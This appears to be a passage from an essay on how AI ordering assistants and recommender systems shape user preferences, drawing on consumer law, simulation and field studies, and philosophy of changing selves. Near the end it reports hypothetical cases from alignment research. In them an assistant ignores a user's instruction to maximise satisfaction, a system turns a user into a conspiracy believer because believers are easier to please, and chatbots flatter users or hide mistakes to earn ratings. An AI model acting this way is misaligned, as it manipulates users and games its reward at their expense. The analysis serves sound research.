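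A company that earned this much from inattention would have little reason to add a weekly reminder, even though that might be the most useful message its assistant could send. It could also describe the customers who stayed as loyal. Their repeated payments would look like a strong habitual preference until a new card prompted them to decide whether to keep paying.

An assistant that increases revenue may still be serving customers well. The grocery delivery company Instacart reported in 2026 that people placed larger orders when they used its assistant. The assistant may have reminded them of things they needed and saved them a second delivery. It may have persuaded them to buy food they later threw away. Or people may have used it for their bigger shops. To distinguish these explanations, Instacart would have to give the assistant to randomly chosen customers, then look at their spending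 over several weeks and ask what they were glad to have bought.

### Rules on automatic payments

In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 covers online sales in which a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to further charges. The seller must disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and give them a simple way to stop the payments. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had enrolled people in its Prime membership without their consent and made it hard to leave. A broader commission rule would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

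US law also lets people treat unordered goods that arrive by post as a gift. A bookseller that carried out Sunstein's scheme without customers' consent would therefore have no right to payment, although almost three in ten of his respondents approved of the idea.

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive similarly frees consumers from paying for goods they did not request, and not replying doesn't count as consent. An online order button must make clear that pressing it commits the customer to paying. EU rules on unfair contract terms also cover some automatic renewals, for example when the deadline for objecting is unreasonably early. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to offer a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a contract wherever the customer has a right to withdraw, which usually lasts 14 days. That right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, such as an unwanted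 curry.

These laws mainly protect people from paying for things they never agreed to buy. They do little to protect a user who taps "yes" each Friday because the offer arrives when they are hungry. A user who set up a weekly curry order months ago has also given valid consent, even if they no longer want the curry.

### Competition and loyalty to the user

Competition can discourage mistakes that users notice. If an assistant interrupts too often or orders the wrong food, people can turn off its notifications or try another one. But someone who has forgotten a recurring order isn't comparing assistants. Competition may even make this problem worse, since a company that expects customers to forget can afford a lower introductory price than an honest rival can.

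Users may also hesitate to switch assistants because a new one would have to learn their preferences again. Switching would be easier if they could take their order history and settings with them.

Another remedy is a duty of loyalty, which would require the company to run the assistant in the user's interest, as some financial advisers must for their clients. The company would have to base the thresholds on the benefits and harms to the user instead of to itself. It could not put a dish first because the restaurant had paid a commission, or leave out a reminder because customers might cancel. An outside auditor could check some of this by comparing how the assistant treats profitable and unprofitable suggestions that users are equally likely to want.

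Such a duty would be harder to enforce if the company could claim that repetition was good for the user. It might say it offers the curry every week because the user enjoys it, and its records of accepted offers would seem to support this. An auditor would need other evidence, such as ratings after the meal or the choices of similar users who received no offer.

Companies could also charge users for the assistant instead of taking a share of each sale. This would remove the direct reward for selling more curry. But if the fee renewed automatically, companies would profit from users who had forgotten they were paying.

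## How suggestions change what people later want

An assistant's suggestion can affect what a user later orders and wants. If a user feels like soup one Friday but accepts curry because the assistant suggests it, their order history will overstate how often they want curry. After many such evenings, they may come to like curry more, or they may get sick of it.

### Three effects of a suggestion

A suggestion can change what the user likes, but it can also distort the assistant's record of their preferences or make their behaviour more repetitive without changing what they like. If the assistant notes which orders followed its suggestions, it can correct its estimate of what the user wants, but the suggestions still lead the user to eat more curry. Someone might accept a suggested curry every week for a year, then go straight back to soup when the suggestions stop.

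Each effect needs different evidence.

| Effect | Evidence that it has happened |
|---|---|
| The record overstates how often the user wants the usual | The user orders it less often on randomly chosen days when the assistant stays silent |
| Behaviour becomes more repetitive | Users randomly assigned to get suggestions repeat their orders more than users who get none |
| The user likes the usual more | The difference lasts after the suggestions stop, and the users who had them rate the dish higher |

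A study has to assign suggestions to users at random, because people who already like a routine may be more likely to turn suggestions on. If users keep doing something, that doesn't by itself show that they have come to like it more. In the popcorn study, people with strong habits kept eating stale popcorn even though they disliked it as much as everyone else did.

Entrenchment is a rise in repetition that the suggestions themselves cause. It can build through a feedback loop in which suggestions affect choices and those choices become the data for later suggestions.

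### How a small push could add up

Suppose a user wants their usual lunch on 60% of working days. The assistant suggests it every day, and the user accepts it on a quarter of the days when they want something else. They then order the usual on 70% of days (0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4), although their taste hasn't changed.

If their taste never changes, the figure stays at 70% however long the suggestions continue. But suppose that each week the want moves a fifth of the way towards what the user has been ordering:

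share ordered = w + 0.25 × (1 − w)

w next week = w + 0.2 × (share ordered − w)

Here w is the share of days on which the user would want the usual if the assistant said nothing. In the first week it rises from 60% to 62%. The rise gradually slows because fewer days remain on which the user would want something else.

| Weeks of suggestions | Wants the usual | Orders the usual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% |
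| 14 | 80% | 85% |
| 26 | 89% | 92% |
| 52 | 97% | 98% |

The model overstates how certain entrenchment is. As long as the user sometimes gives in and the want follows behaviour at all, w approaches 100%, and the particular numbers affect only how fast. If the user gave in on a tenth of the days instead of a quarter, w would still reach 86% after a year.

The model also leaves out satiation. Suppose the user tires of the usual when they eat it on more than the original 60% of days, and each extra 10 percentage points of orders lowers the want by 1 point a week. The want then levels off at about 68%. If each extra 10 points lowers it by 4 points a week, the want falls to about 54%, while the user still orders the usual on about 66% of days. In that case, the suggestions would make the user want their favourite lunch less, but the order history wouldn't show it. The outcome probably depends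 on the food, since people in one experiment tired of chocolate but not of french fries.

The basic model makes a testable prediction. If the suggestions stop after 14 weeks, the user's want will stay at 80%, because the user will then order only what they want and nothing will lower it.

### Simulated users

Simulations help separate the effects because researchers decide in advance what each simulated user likes. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and had each repeatedly choose one item, with a bias towards items near the top of a recommended list. When the software learned from their choices only once, similar users' choices temporarily became slightly more alike than their tastes justified. When it retrained after every round, their choices became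 too alike with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who got the least enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had converged the most.

Tastes never change in this simulation, so the convergence comes from software that wrongly counts recommended choices as evidence of taste. But the users never choose the same item twice, and the researchers measured how similar users were to each other, not how much each user repeated their own choices. The result is therefore more relevant to an assistant that uses similar shoppers' orders than to one that learns only from its own user.

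Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting choices to account for the influence of recommendations could increase enjoyment and reduce the convergence. They also advise companies to log what the software was recommending when each choice was made. In the lunch example, the assistant could stay silent on a random tenth of days and count only those orders. On average, this would give the correct figure of 60%. But a year has only about 26 such lunches, so the estimate for one user could be off by nearly 20 percentage points, and a company would have to combine results from many users.

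Other researchers model tastes that can change. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a study from Harvard and Facebook, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) assume that users like well-matched items slightly more than the software predicts, and poorly matched ones slightly less. With one plausible setting, if the software predicts a 70% chance that a user will enjoy an item, the real chance is about 73%. The software then raises its estimate, but the real chance is again slightly higher. They prove that the estimated preferences grow stronger at every step and have no stable resting point, although the drift almost disappears once the user has a firm opinion.

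That proof shows what follows if users drift in this way, but not whether they do. The researchers also ran an experiment on a real video service, where showing people less potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%. This suggests that a company can sometimes gain by limiting such content, but it doesn't show that anyone's tastes had drifted.

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticise models that predict unlimited interest in one kind of content, and models in which the software's estimate of what a user likes directly changes what the user likes. They built models of three effects that psychologists have studied.

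| Effect | How preferences move | If the software keeps offering the same item |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Part of the way towards whatever the user sees | They settle on that item |
| Operant conditioning | Towards items that are better than expected, and away from items that are worse | They rise, collapse and may start to rise again |
| Hedonic adaptation | Part of the way back to a long-term baseline | They return to the baseline |

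In Curmei and colleagues' formula for operant conditioning, the first few curries are better than the user expects, so they like curry more. Their expectations then rise, and one slightly disappointing curry can make them like curry less and less, because each later one also falls short of what they remember. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, which may be a reason to doubt the formula.

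Experiments support both mere exposure and hedonic adaptation, which can have opposite effects on what people want. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, people looked at pictures of invented products and rated the products' proportions about 0.2 points more attractive, on a 7-point scale, with each additional viewing. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. If hedonic adaptation also moved the want in the lunch model a twentieth of the way back towards 60% each week, the want would level off at 80% instead of approaching 100%. It would then gradually fall after the suggestions stopped.

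Curmei and colleagues also simulated a recommender designed to keep users' tastes moving in one direction. It produced more engagement and more variety than a standard method. An assistant may therefore have changed its user's tastes even if the user's order history is varied.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, February 2026) complicates the idea that recommendations narrow what each person consumes. The researchers simulated two years of choices, using data on 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 music listeners. Each simulated user took some items from a list of 20 recommendations and chose the rest independently. The researchers varied the recommended share from zero to 100%, tried eight kinds of recommender and retrained them every month.

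By the end, music listeners who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly across artists. The effect on individual Amazon shoppers was small and depended on the recommender, but Amazon purchases as a whole generally became more concentrated on popular products. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally well and close to 1 when a few products account for almost all sales. With one recommender, it rose from 0.71 when shoppers ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they followed only the recommendations.

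The measure of individual variety counts only how evenly a person spreads their choices over the items they have already tried. A user who alternates between curry and soup scores 0, the best possible. A user who orders curry sixteen times and four other dishes once each gets a worse score, 0.6, despite having tried five dishes instead of two. Barlacchi and colleagues say that with one recommender, listeners' choices became more even because they redistributed their attention among music they already played.

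Over time, each simulated user's consumption became less even, whatever share of it came from recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. But evenness also fell when users received no recommendations, so the decline alone doesn't show that recommendations caused it. When users chose independently, 40% of their options came from the items they had consumed most often, which could make them repeat themselves even without recommendations.

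*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, describes an earlier simulation that found the opposite: heavier reliance on recommendations reduced the variety of what people consumed. The paper's own simulations show that some algorithms reduce variety over time, and that adjusting the recommendations can have a lasting effect on how much they favour popular items. Because the results depend so much on the algorithm, the measure and the assumed behaviour, only evidence from real people can show how large the effects are.

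### Evidence from listeners and shoppers

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment Spotify ran in April 2019 with 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast in its app. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, software chose the podcasts to fit each person's music listening. The other group saw podcasts popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

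Over two weeks, the personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts. But among people who played any, those in the personalised group spread their listening less widely across categories such as comedy and true crime. Their average variety score was 11.5% lower, roughly the difference between splitting lunches 60–40 between two dishes and 72–28. The two sets of listeners were not fully comparable, because the personalised shelf attracted people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. But the researchers estimate that variety also fell among people who would have listened either way.

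The personalised group also played 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, where both groups had the same recommendations, and the podcasts they played there were 3.3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect people's preferences. Yet after the experiment ended, the differences between the groups quickly shrank and in some cases disappeared. If the shelf had changed what people wanted as in the basic lunch model, the differences should have lasted.

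Two weeks may be too short to change anyone's taste, and the follow-up was not a clean comparison because Spotify removed the shelf for a while, then gave everyone the personalised version in late May. The experiment is strong evidence that suggestions change behaviour while they are on the screen, but weak evidence about whether they change what people like. The effect on variety may not hold generally. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher.

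Groceries are closer to the Friday curry, because people buy the same items repeatedly. Chintala, Liaukonytė and Yang (2024), in *Browsing the Aisles or Browsing the App*, compared about two million shopping trips made in person or through Instacart. Within the same household, successive online baskets from one retailer had twice as many items in common as successive baskets from the physical shop. Online baskets also contained 13% fewer fresh vegetables and 5% to 7% fewer impulse purchases such as sweets. Fleischman (2023), in *Online grocery baskets less varied than in-store carts*, reports that the data covered 4,388 participants over three years and that online baskets were about 10% less varied.

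The researchers suspect that Instacart's "Buy it again" feature is one reason online baskets are more repetitive, but they could not observe who used it. Instacart reports that 20% to 30% of items come from that list and 40% to 50% from search. People who search have to think of a product first, so they may repeat themselves even without suggestions. A household might also order its staples online and visit the shop when it wants something new. The study therefore can't determine how much of the repetition the suggestions cause.

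Shoppers also fall into repetitive phases without an assistant. Riefer, Prior, Blair and colleagues (2017) studied how people alternate between trying new products and returning to familiar ones in *Coherency-maximizing exploration in the supermarket*. People who often tried new products in one category tended to do so in others, and their overall rate of exploring stayed stable for years, according to *New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017). Still, they went through periods of exploring and periods of sticking with a favourite. Bradley Love, one of the researchers, told Research Live that these tendencies seem to reinforce themselves (*When people are willing to try new products*).

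If a user entered a repetitive phase just after installing an assistant, comparing their orders before and after would make it seem that the assistant caused the repetition. State dependence, in which one purchase makes the next more likely, could produce the same pattern. A test of entrenchment therefore needs a group that gets no suggestions over the same weeks.

Newer experiments show that suggestions can also move people away from their usual purchases. In a randomised trial, researchers sent families with young children healthy recipes each week. For half the families, they also filled an Instacart cart with the ingredients, and the families could remove or replace anything before paying. Abiero, who works for Instacart, writes in *New University at Buffalo & Instacart Research* that the families with filled carts bought more nutritious food at no extra cost. *Feasibility and implementation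 of a grocery shopping intervention for adults* describes a smaller pilot in which 16 of 21 adults who had or were at risk of type 2 diabetes said they planned to buy the suggested items in future.

Purchases are better evidence of what people will do than their plans to buy something again, but they don't show that tastes have changed. *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging* reports that a vegetarian default more than doubled sales of vegetarian items, and that the increase was still there ten weeks later. This is good evidence that a default can keep working after the novelty has worn off. To show that people had come to prefer vegetarian food, the researchers would have to remove the default and see what people ordered.

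### Whether choosing something makes people like it

People may like an option more because they chose it, which psychologists call choice-induced preference change. In Jack Brehm's classic experiment, published in 1956, women rated several household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them all again. On average, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower.

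In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that such results could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a user's liking for curry is 8 out of 10 and for soup 7, but their ratings vary a little from day to day. On Monday they rate both 7, then choose the curry because they like it more. On Tuesday they rate the curry 8 and the soup 7. The ratings have moved apart in favor of the chosen dish, but the user already preferred curry before making the choice.

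To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before they chose. The gap between their ratings also grew in favor of the option they later chose, even though the choice hadn't happened yet and couldn't have caused the change. The classic experiment therefore exaggerates the effect of choosing and can't show on its own that the effect exists.

Later researchers looked for choices that reveal nothing about existing preferences. In a 2010 experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues had people choose between two holiday destinations without seeing which was which, then told them what they had picked. People rated the destination higher afterwards if they believed they had chosen it themselves, but not if a computer had made the choice. In 2012, Sharot and colleagues reported that changes in ratings after ordinary hypothetical choices between destinations were still detectable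 two and a half to three years later. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined experiments that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified and still found a modest effect.

One explanation is that people adjust their preferences to fit their past choices. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* proposes that after each choice, people give more weight to the attributes that favoured it. Someone who picked the curry over the soup because it was spicier would then care more about spice, and might also choose a spicier dish at another restaurant. In a simulation, this process produced strong preferences without outside feedback on whether the choices were good, and in the study's first experiment, people's preferences shifted as predicted.

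If these findings apply to dinner, a user who taps "yes" to an assistant's suggestion of curry might like the curry a little more for having chosen it. If the assistant orders the curry unasked, the user makes no choice, so this effect should be weaker or absent. Even tapping "yes" is a weak kind of choice, because the notification shows no alternative to compare and reject.

Chen and Risen's objection also applies to an assistant's own data. A company might find that users who accept more suggestions give the suggested dishes higher ratings. The suggestions may have made these users like the dishes more, or the users may have accepted more often because they already liked the dishes.

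### From media feeds to reorder prompts

Much of the evidence on recommendations comes from music, podcasts and videos, and some of it probably overstates how much a reorder prompt changes taste. Spotify's shelf introduced people to podcasts they had never played, whereas the Friday prompt offers a dish the user has already eaten sixteen times and has had plenty of chances to get used to. A feed can also make dozens of suggestions in an hour, while the prompt appears once a week. Playing another podcast costs a subscriber nothing extra, but a second curry costs money and the user may be full. With a weekly prompt, a want therefore probably moves less than a fifth of the way towards behaviour each week.

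Other features of the prompt could make repetition more likely. A feed usually mixes familiar and unfamiliar items, whereas "Your usual curry?" always suggests a familiar one. If the prompt arrives at six every Friday, it is also a stable cue that can trigger a habit. A reorder prompt may therefore be more likely to strengthen a user's habits than to change their tastes.

The findings about distorted records apply most directly to personal assistants. An assistant that learns from orders it prompted has the same problem as a video recommender, whatever it sells. Withholding some suggestions at random would help in both cases.

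A company could measure the other effects by randomly giving half its users a daily prompt for their usual lunch for 14 weeks, then stopping it. If all of them started with the wants in the lunch model, the group with prompts would order the usual at these rates:

| What the prompts affect | In week 14 | After they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Behaviour only | 70% | 60% |
| Behaviour and later wants | 85% | 80% |

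The company should also ask both groups how much they enjoyed their lunches. If the group with prompts kept ordering the usual more often but didn't enjoy it more than the other group, the prompts probably built a habit without making people like the food more.

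## Whether earlier, present or later preferences should govern

Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to ask which preferences an assistant should serve when a person's preferences change. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what Alice wants now. If it places the order, her earlier instruction was useless, because she gave it for exactly this situation.

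### A binding instruction and a habit

Unlike Alice, the user who ordered curry on sixteen Fridays never asked anyone to hold them to it, so an assistant that orders soup on request goes against nothing they said. Even a healthy habit would not give an assistant permission to refuse. If Alice had only eaten salad for twenty weeks and then asked for a burger, the assistant could infer only that the request was unusual. Her actual instruction was about her later requests. An assistant that refuses her the burger is therefore carrying out her own decision, which weakens the usual complaint about paternalism.

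In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) explains why people might want to bind themselves. Someone wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that, after logging on, they will want to stay for thirty. Staying off altogether would mean missing the five minutes. An app that logs them out after five minutes gives them almost exactly what they wanted. Alice uses her assistant in the same way.

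Some philosophers hold that a rational person who adopts a plan, such as eating well, should follow it even after their preferences change. Pettigrew objects that someone who adopted a plan for their whole life could then never act on a change of mind. He sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. The same objection applies to an assistant that treats an instruction as permanent.

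Binding also takes options away, which many philosophers think makes people less autonomous. The assistant's refusal reduces Alice's autonomy if autonomy belongs to her as she is at a given moment, but if it belongs to her over her whole life, she may be more autonomous for having bound herself. Pettigrew raises this problem without settling it.

How long the change lasts matters. In the social media example, the person's original preference returns once they log off. If Alice's craving will be gone by tomorrow, her earlier and later preferences agree, and only tonight's differs. If she has decided after months of dieting that the diet isn't worth the misery, she may never regret the burger. And if her doctor has told her that she can eat what she likes, the reason for the instruction has gone, so the assistant may not have to choose between her preferences.

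### Whether past desires still count

People do not usually think they should satisfy desires they have lost. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers someone who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young but no longer wants to be. Most people would say he has no reason to write poems now.

Some desires are conditional on their own persistence, in that the person wants the thing only if they will still want it when the time comes. Someone who plans on Monday to have curry on Friday usually wants it only if they still feel like it on Friday. The young man's desire to be a poet was not conditional in this way, because he wanted to be one whatever he might come to want later. Parfit uses such cases to argue against the view that a person's good consists in satisfying their desires, no matter when they have them. That view implies that past desires should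 count as well as future ones, which few people believe.

Alice's desire to eat well is also unconditional. Bykvist (2007) gives a similar example in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, where he wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he becomes dishonest and lazy. Her unconditional desire explains why Alice would give an instruction meant to survive a change of mind. It doesn't show that the instruction should prevail, since the young man's desire to be a poet was unconditional too.

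Another of Parfit's examples makes a better case for the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to regard the man asking as a corrupted later self and not as him. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that only the young man she made the promise to could release her, and that he no longer exists.

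Alice's assistant is in a position similar to the wife's, but the case for holding Alice to her word is weaker. The nobleman's promise protects peasants who would otherwise get nothing, while Alice's dinner mainly affects Alice. The wife also knew the young man and can judge whether he would have seen the request as a betrayal. The assistant may have only one sentence to go on, and Alice perhaps wasn't thinking of her birthday when she said it.

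### When the choice changes the standard

Sometimes a person's later preferences depend on what they choose now. In one of Bykvist's examples, a philosopher can either teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life he chooses, he will come to prefer it. In another, someone deciding whether to get married will come to prefer whichever option they didn't choose. So if the better life is the one the person prefers, which life is better depends on which one they are living.

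A version with dinners shows that the problem is more fundamental. Suppose a user is choosing between a year of curry every Friday and a year of cooking every Friday. A positive number means they would like that year, and a negative number means they would dislike it.

| What they choose | Their attitude to a year of curry | Their attitude to a year of cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0 | −2 |
| Cooking | 8 | 6 |

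Perhaps cooking would make them more enthusiastic about food in general, including the curries they were missing. They would then prefer the year of curry whichever year they chose, which suggests that curry is better for them. But they would be indifferent to the year of curry while living it, and would like the year of cooking while living that. This suggests that the year of cooking is good for them and the year of curry isn't, so curry can't be better.

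Bykvist resolves the contradiction by giving up the idea that a person's preference between two lives settles which is better. He counts only how each possible self would feel about the life it would lead. The curry eater's feeling about a year of curry scores 0 and the cook's feeling about a year of cooking scores 6, so the year of cooking is better, even though the cook would sometimes long for a curry.

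This gives an assistant a reason to suggest cooking before the year begins. It does not help with Alice's request, because Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life and leaves conflicts between attitudes at different times to another theory. He also assumes that the attitudes are autonomous. Without that assumption, a company could make its product better for people just by making them love it. If a year of persuasive notifications would raise the curry eater's attitude from 0 to 9, the year of curry would count as the better one.

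### Weighting the selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) deals with conflicts between a person's preferences over time by treating the person as a group of selves, each with its own values. He says the self making a decision should act for the whole group by taking a weighted average of how much each self values each option.

Suppose Alice's two selves score the options like this:

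| | Healthy food | Fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Alice | 8 | 2 |
| Present Alice | 3 | 7 |

If w is the weight of the earlier self and 1 − w is the weight of the present self, then:

- healthy food: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- fast food: 2w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 5w

The options tie at 5 points each when w is 0.4. The healthy food is better at higher values of w, and the fast food is better at lower values.

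If tomorrow's Alice also counts, the result depends on how long the change lasts, which the assistant can't tell from tonight's request. If the craving passes, she will again score healthy food 8 and fast food 2. With equal weights for all three selves, healthy food then averages 6.3 and fast food 3.7. If the change is permanent, she will score healthy food 3 and fast food 7, and fast food wins by 5.3 to 4.7.

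*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) lists some considerations that bear on how much weight to give past, present and future selves. Every self should normally get some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices that benefit the present one may deserve more, and so may a future self whom the decision will affect most. People may also give more weight to selves who resemble them, but they don't have to. Alice's earlier self may therefore deserve more weight if her health has improved because she spent months eating food she didn't enjoy, and her later self may deserve more if the burger might make her ill next week.

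None of this establishes whether w is above or below 0.4. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because it barely restricts the weights people may give their different selves. Burri discusses Fernando, who can now commit 10% of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should give to charity, partly because people may give more weight to a self whose values are close to their present ones.

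Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. The same reasoning would tell her to commit the money to portraits. If it seems she should choose charity instead, the answer depends on the moral quality of the values, not on their closeness. The theory can account for this by giving more weight to better values, but then people have to decide which values are better before they can apply the weighting.

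Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* that people may not know how much their past selves valued something, because memory is unreliable. An assistant that recorded what Alice said at the time could help. Putting her past and present scores on a common scale would be harder. If present Alice's feelings are twice as strong as the table suggests, her scores should be 6 and 14. The options would then tie when her earlier self has a weight of about 0.57 instead of 0.4, so an earlier self with a weight of 0.5 would lose instead of winning.

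On a simpler view, which Strohmaier and Messerli attribute to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, people should act on their current values, even if that stops their future selves from getting what they want. This works for someone making a single decision. But it implies that Alice should hold the assistant to her instruction when she gives it and release the assistant when she wants the burger. The assistant has heard both requests, so it still needs a reason to follow one over the other.

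Pettigrew's theory is also about how people should decide for themselves. An assistant that picked a weight of 0.5 for Alice's earlier self and then refused the burger would be acting on its own view of how she should live. It would need evidence of the weights she would choose. Her instruction is some evidence that she wanted her earlier self to count for a lot, but her later request suggests she has changed her mind about that too.

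### Approval that the nudge itself creates

A designer might instead ask whether people are glad afterwards that the assistant influenced them. Thaler and Sunstein proposed a similar test, "as judged by themselves", for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it steers would judge themselves better off for it. Pettigrew takes this to mean what they would say if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational ways of thinking. People who would rather make their own mistakes can say they are glad of what they chose but not of having been nudged.

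L. A. Paul and Sunstein noticed that the test goes wrong when the nudge changes what people value. In Pettigrew's example, someone prefers to stay child-free, but the government nudges them into adopting. They grow to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government steered them towards something they didn't want, knowing that this would make them want it.

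The same could happen with dinner suggestions. Suppose a user is trying to cook more, and a company sends them an offer of curry every Friday for a year. By the end, they love the curry, have forgotten about cooking, and are grateful for the offers. There is little evidence so far that suggestions change people's tastes this much, but if they did, the user's gratitude would not show that the company was right to send the offers.

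An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after. The nudge towards adoption would then fail, because the person objected to it beforehand. But Pettigrew argues that a nudge can pass both times and still be bad for someone. In his example, a person values their life very highly and would value it slightly more with a child. If they adopt, they will value their whole life much less, but will still prefer it to a life without the child. The numbers show how much each self values each life:

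| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

This person favours adoption both before and after, yet adopting takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12.

Pettigrew's repair is to ask at both times, but to use the weighted average of the selves' preferences instead of the preferences of the moment. Suppose the present self has weight ¾ and the later self ¼. Before the decision, life as a parent is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and life without a child is worth 120, so the nudge fails, as it should.

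The repaired test gives a more awkward result for the first person, who will love being a parent. Before adopting, they value life without a child at 12 and life as a parent at 8. After adopting, they value life as a parent at 128. With the same weights, life as a parent is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 before the decision, far more than 12. The repaired test therefore permits the nudge that made the original test look wrong. Giving the later self a weight of only about 3.4% is enough for adoption to score higher. A nudge that creates a strong enough preference can pass unless the person gives their future self almost no weight.

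Pettigrew accepts such nudges as legitimate only if the government knows how much weight a person gives to their past, present and future selves, or has strong evidence of the weights they would choose if they thought about it. Otherwise, the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to political propaganda in schools. A company that sells dinners has less power than a government, but it profits from the preference it creates. Without evidence of how a user would weigh their present wish to cook against a future love of curry, it can't use the repaired test to justify its offers.

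### An assistant that can change what its user wants

Carroll and colleagues also describe a version of Alice's story in which nobody set out to manipulate her. Her assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her instruction and supports her fast-food routine. She does end up satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

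They model such cases as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each step has a state of the world and a "cognitive state", which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule that scores the assistant's actions as a person in that state would. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the same rule applies throughout, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. In a dynamic-reward process, designers must decide which cognitive states' scores to add up before they can define the best policy.

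In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer. If it does nothing, he goes back to normal. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 when he is his ordinary self and +100 when he is a believer. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and there are five steps.

Under the real-time objective, Bob scores each action according to the state he is in at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because he is still his ordinary self. The next four score 100 each, so the total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Over n steps, the total is 100 × (n − 2), so turning Bob into a believer scores higher than leaving him alone from the third step. A system could learn to do this because believers are easier to please, even if it wasn't designed to promote conspiracy theories.

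Under the initial objective, the scores come from Bob as he was at the start. If he was his ordinary self, five conspiracy theories score −500, so the system doesn't show them to him. If he was already a believer, they score +500, and the system keeps showing them. Even if he returned to normal by chance and wanted no more of them, the system would draw him back in, because the scores would still come from Bob as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again periodically may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as he is a believer.

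The initial objective can also lead a system to change people in ways that make them miserable. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. An assistant that served only his initial ambition would keep him writing anyway.

We can't tell from Bob's numbers alone whether the influence is bad. The same numbers would fit if he dreaded cooking lessons, came to love them after the first, and lost interest whenever they stopped. Most people would think better of a system that encouraged him to take the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other examples and conclude that the right objective may depend on facts the model leaves out.

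### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose scores count.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Objections the user had earlier don't count |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | It can lock preferences in, or leave the later user unhappy |
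| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had at each moment without the assistant | The assistant can't help the user's preferences develop better than they would have alone, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the assistant must leave the development of their preferences unchanged | It may allow little more than doing nothing |
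| Myopic reward | The user's at this moment, ignoring everything afterwards | It overlooks later harm and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

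Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time already come close to the real-time objective, because people click on what they want at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then score well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

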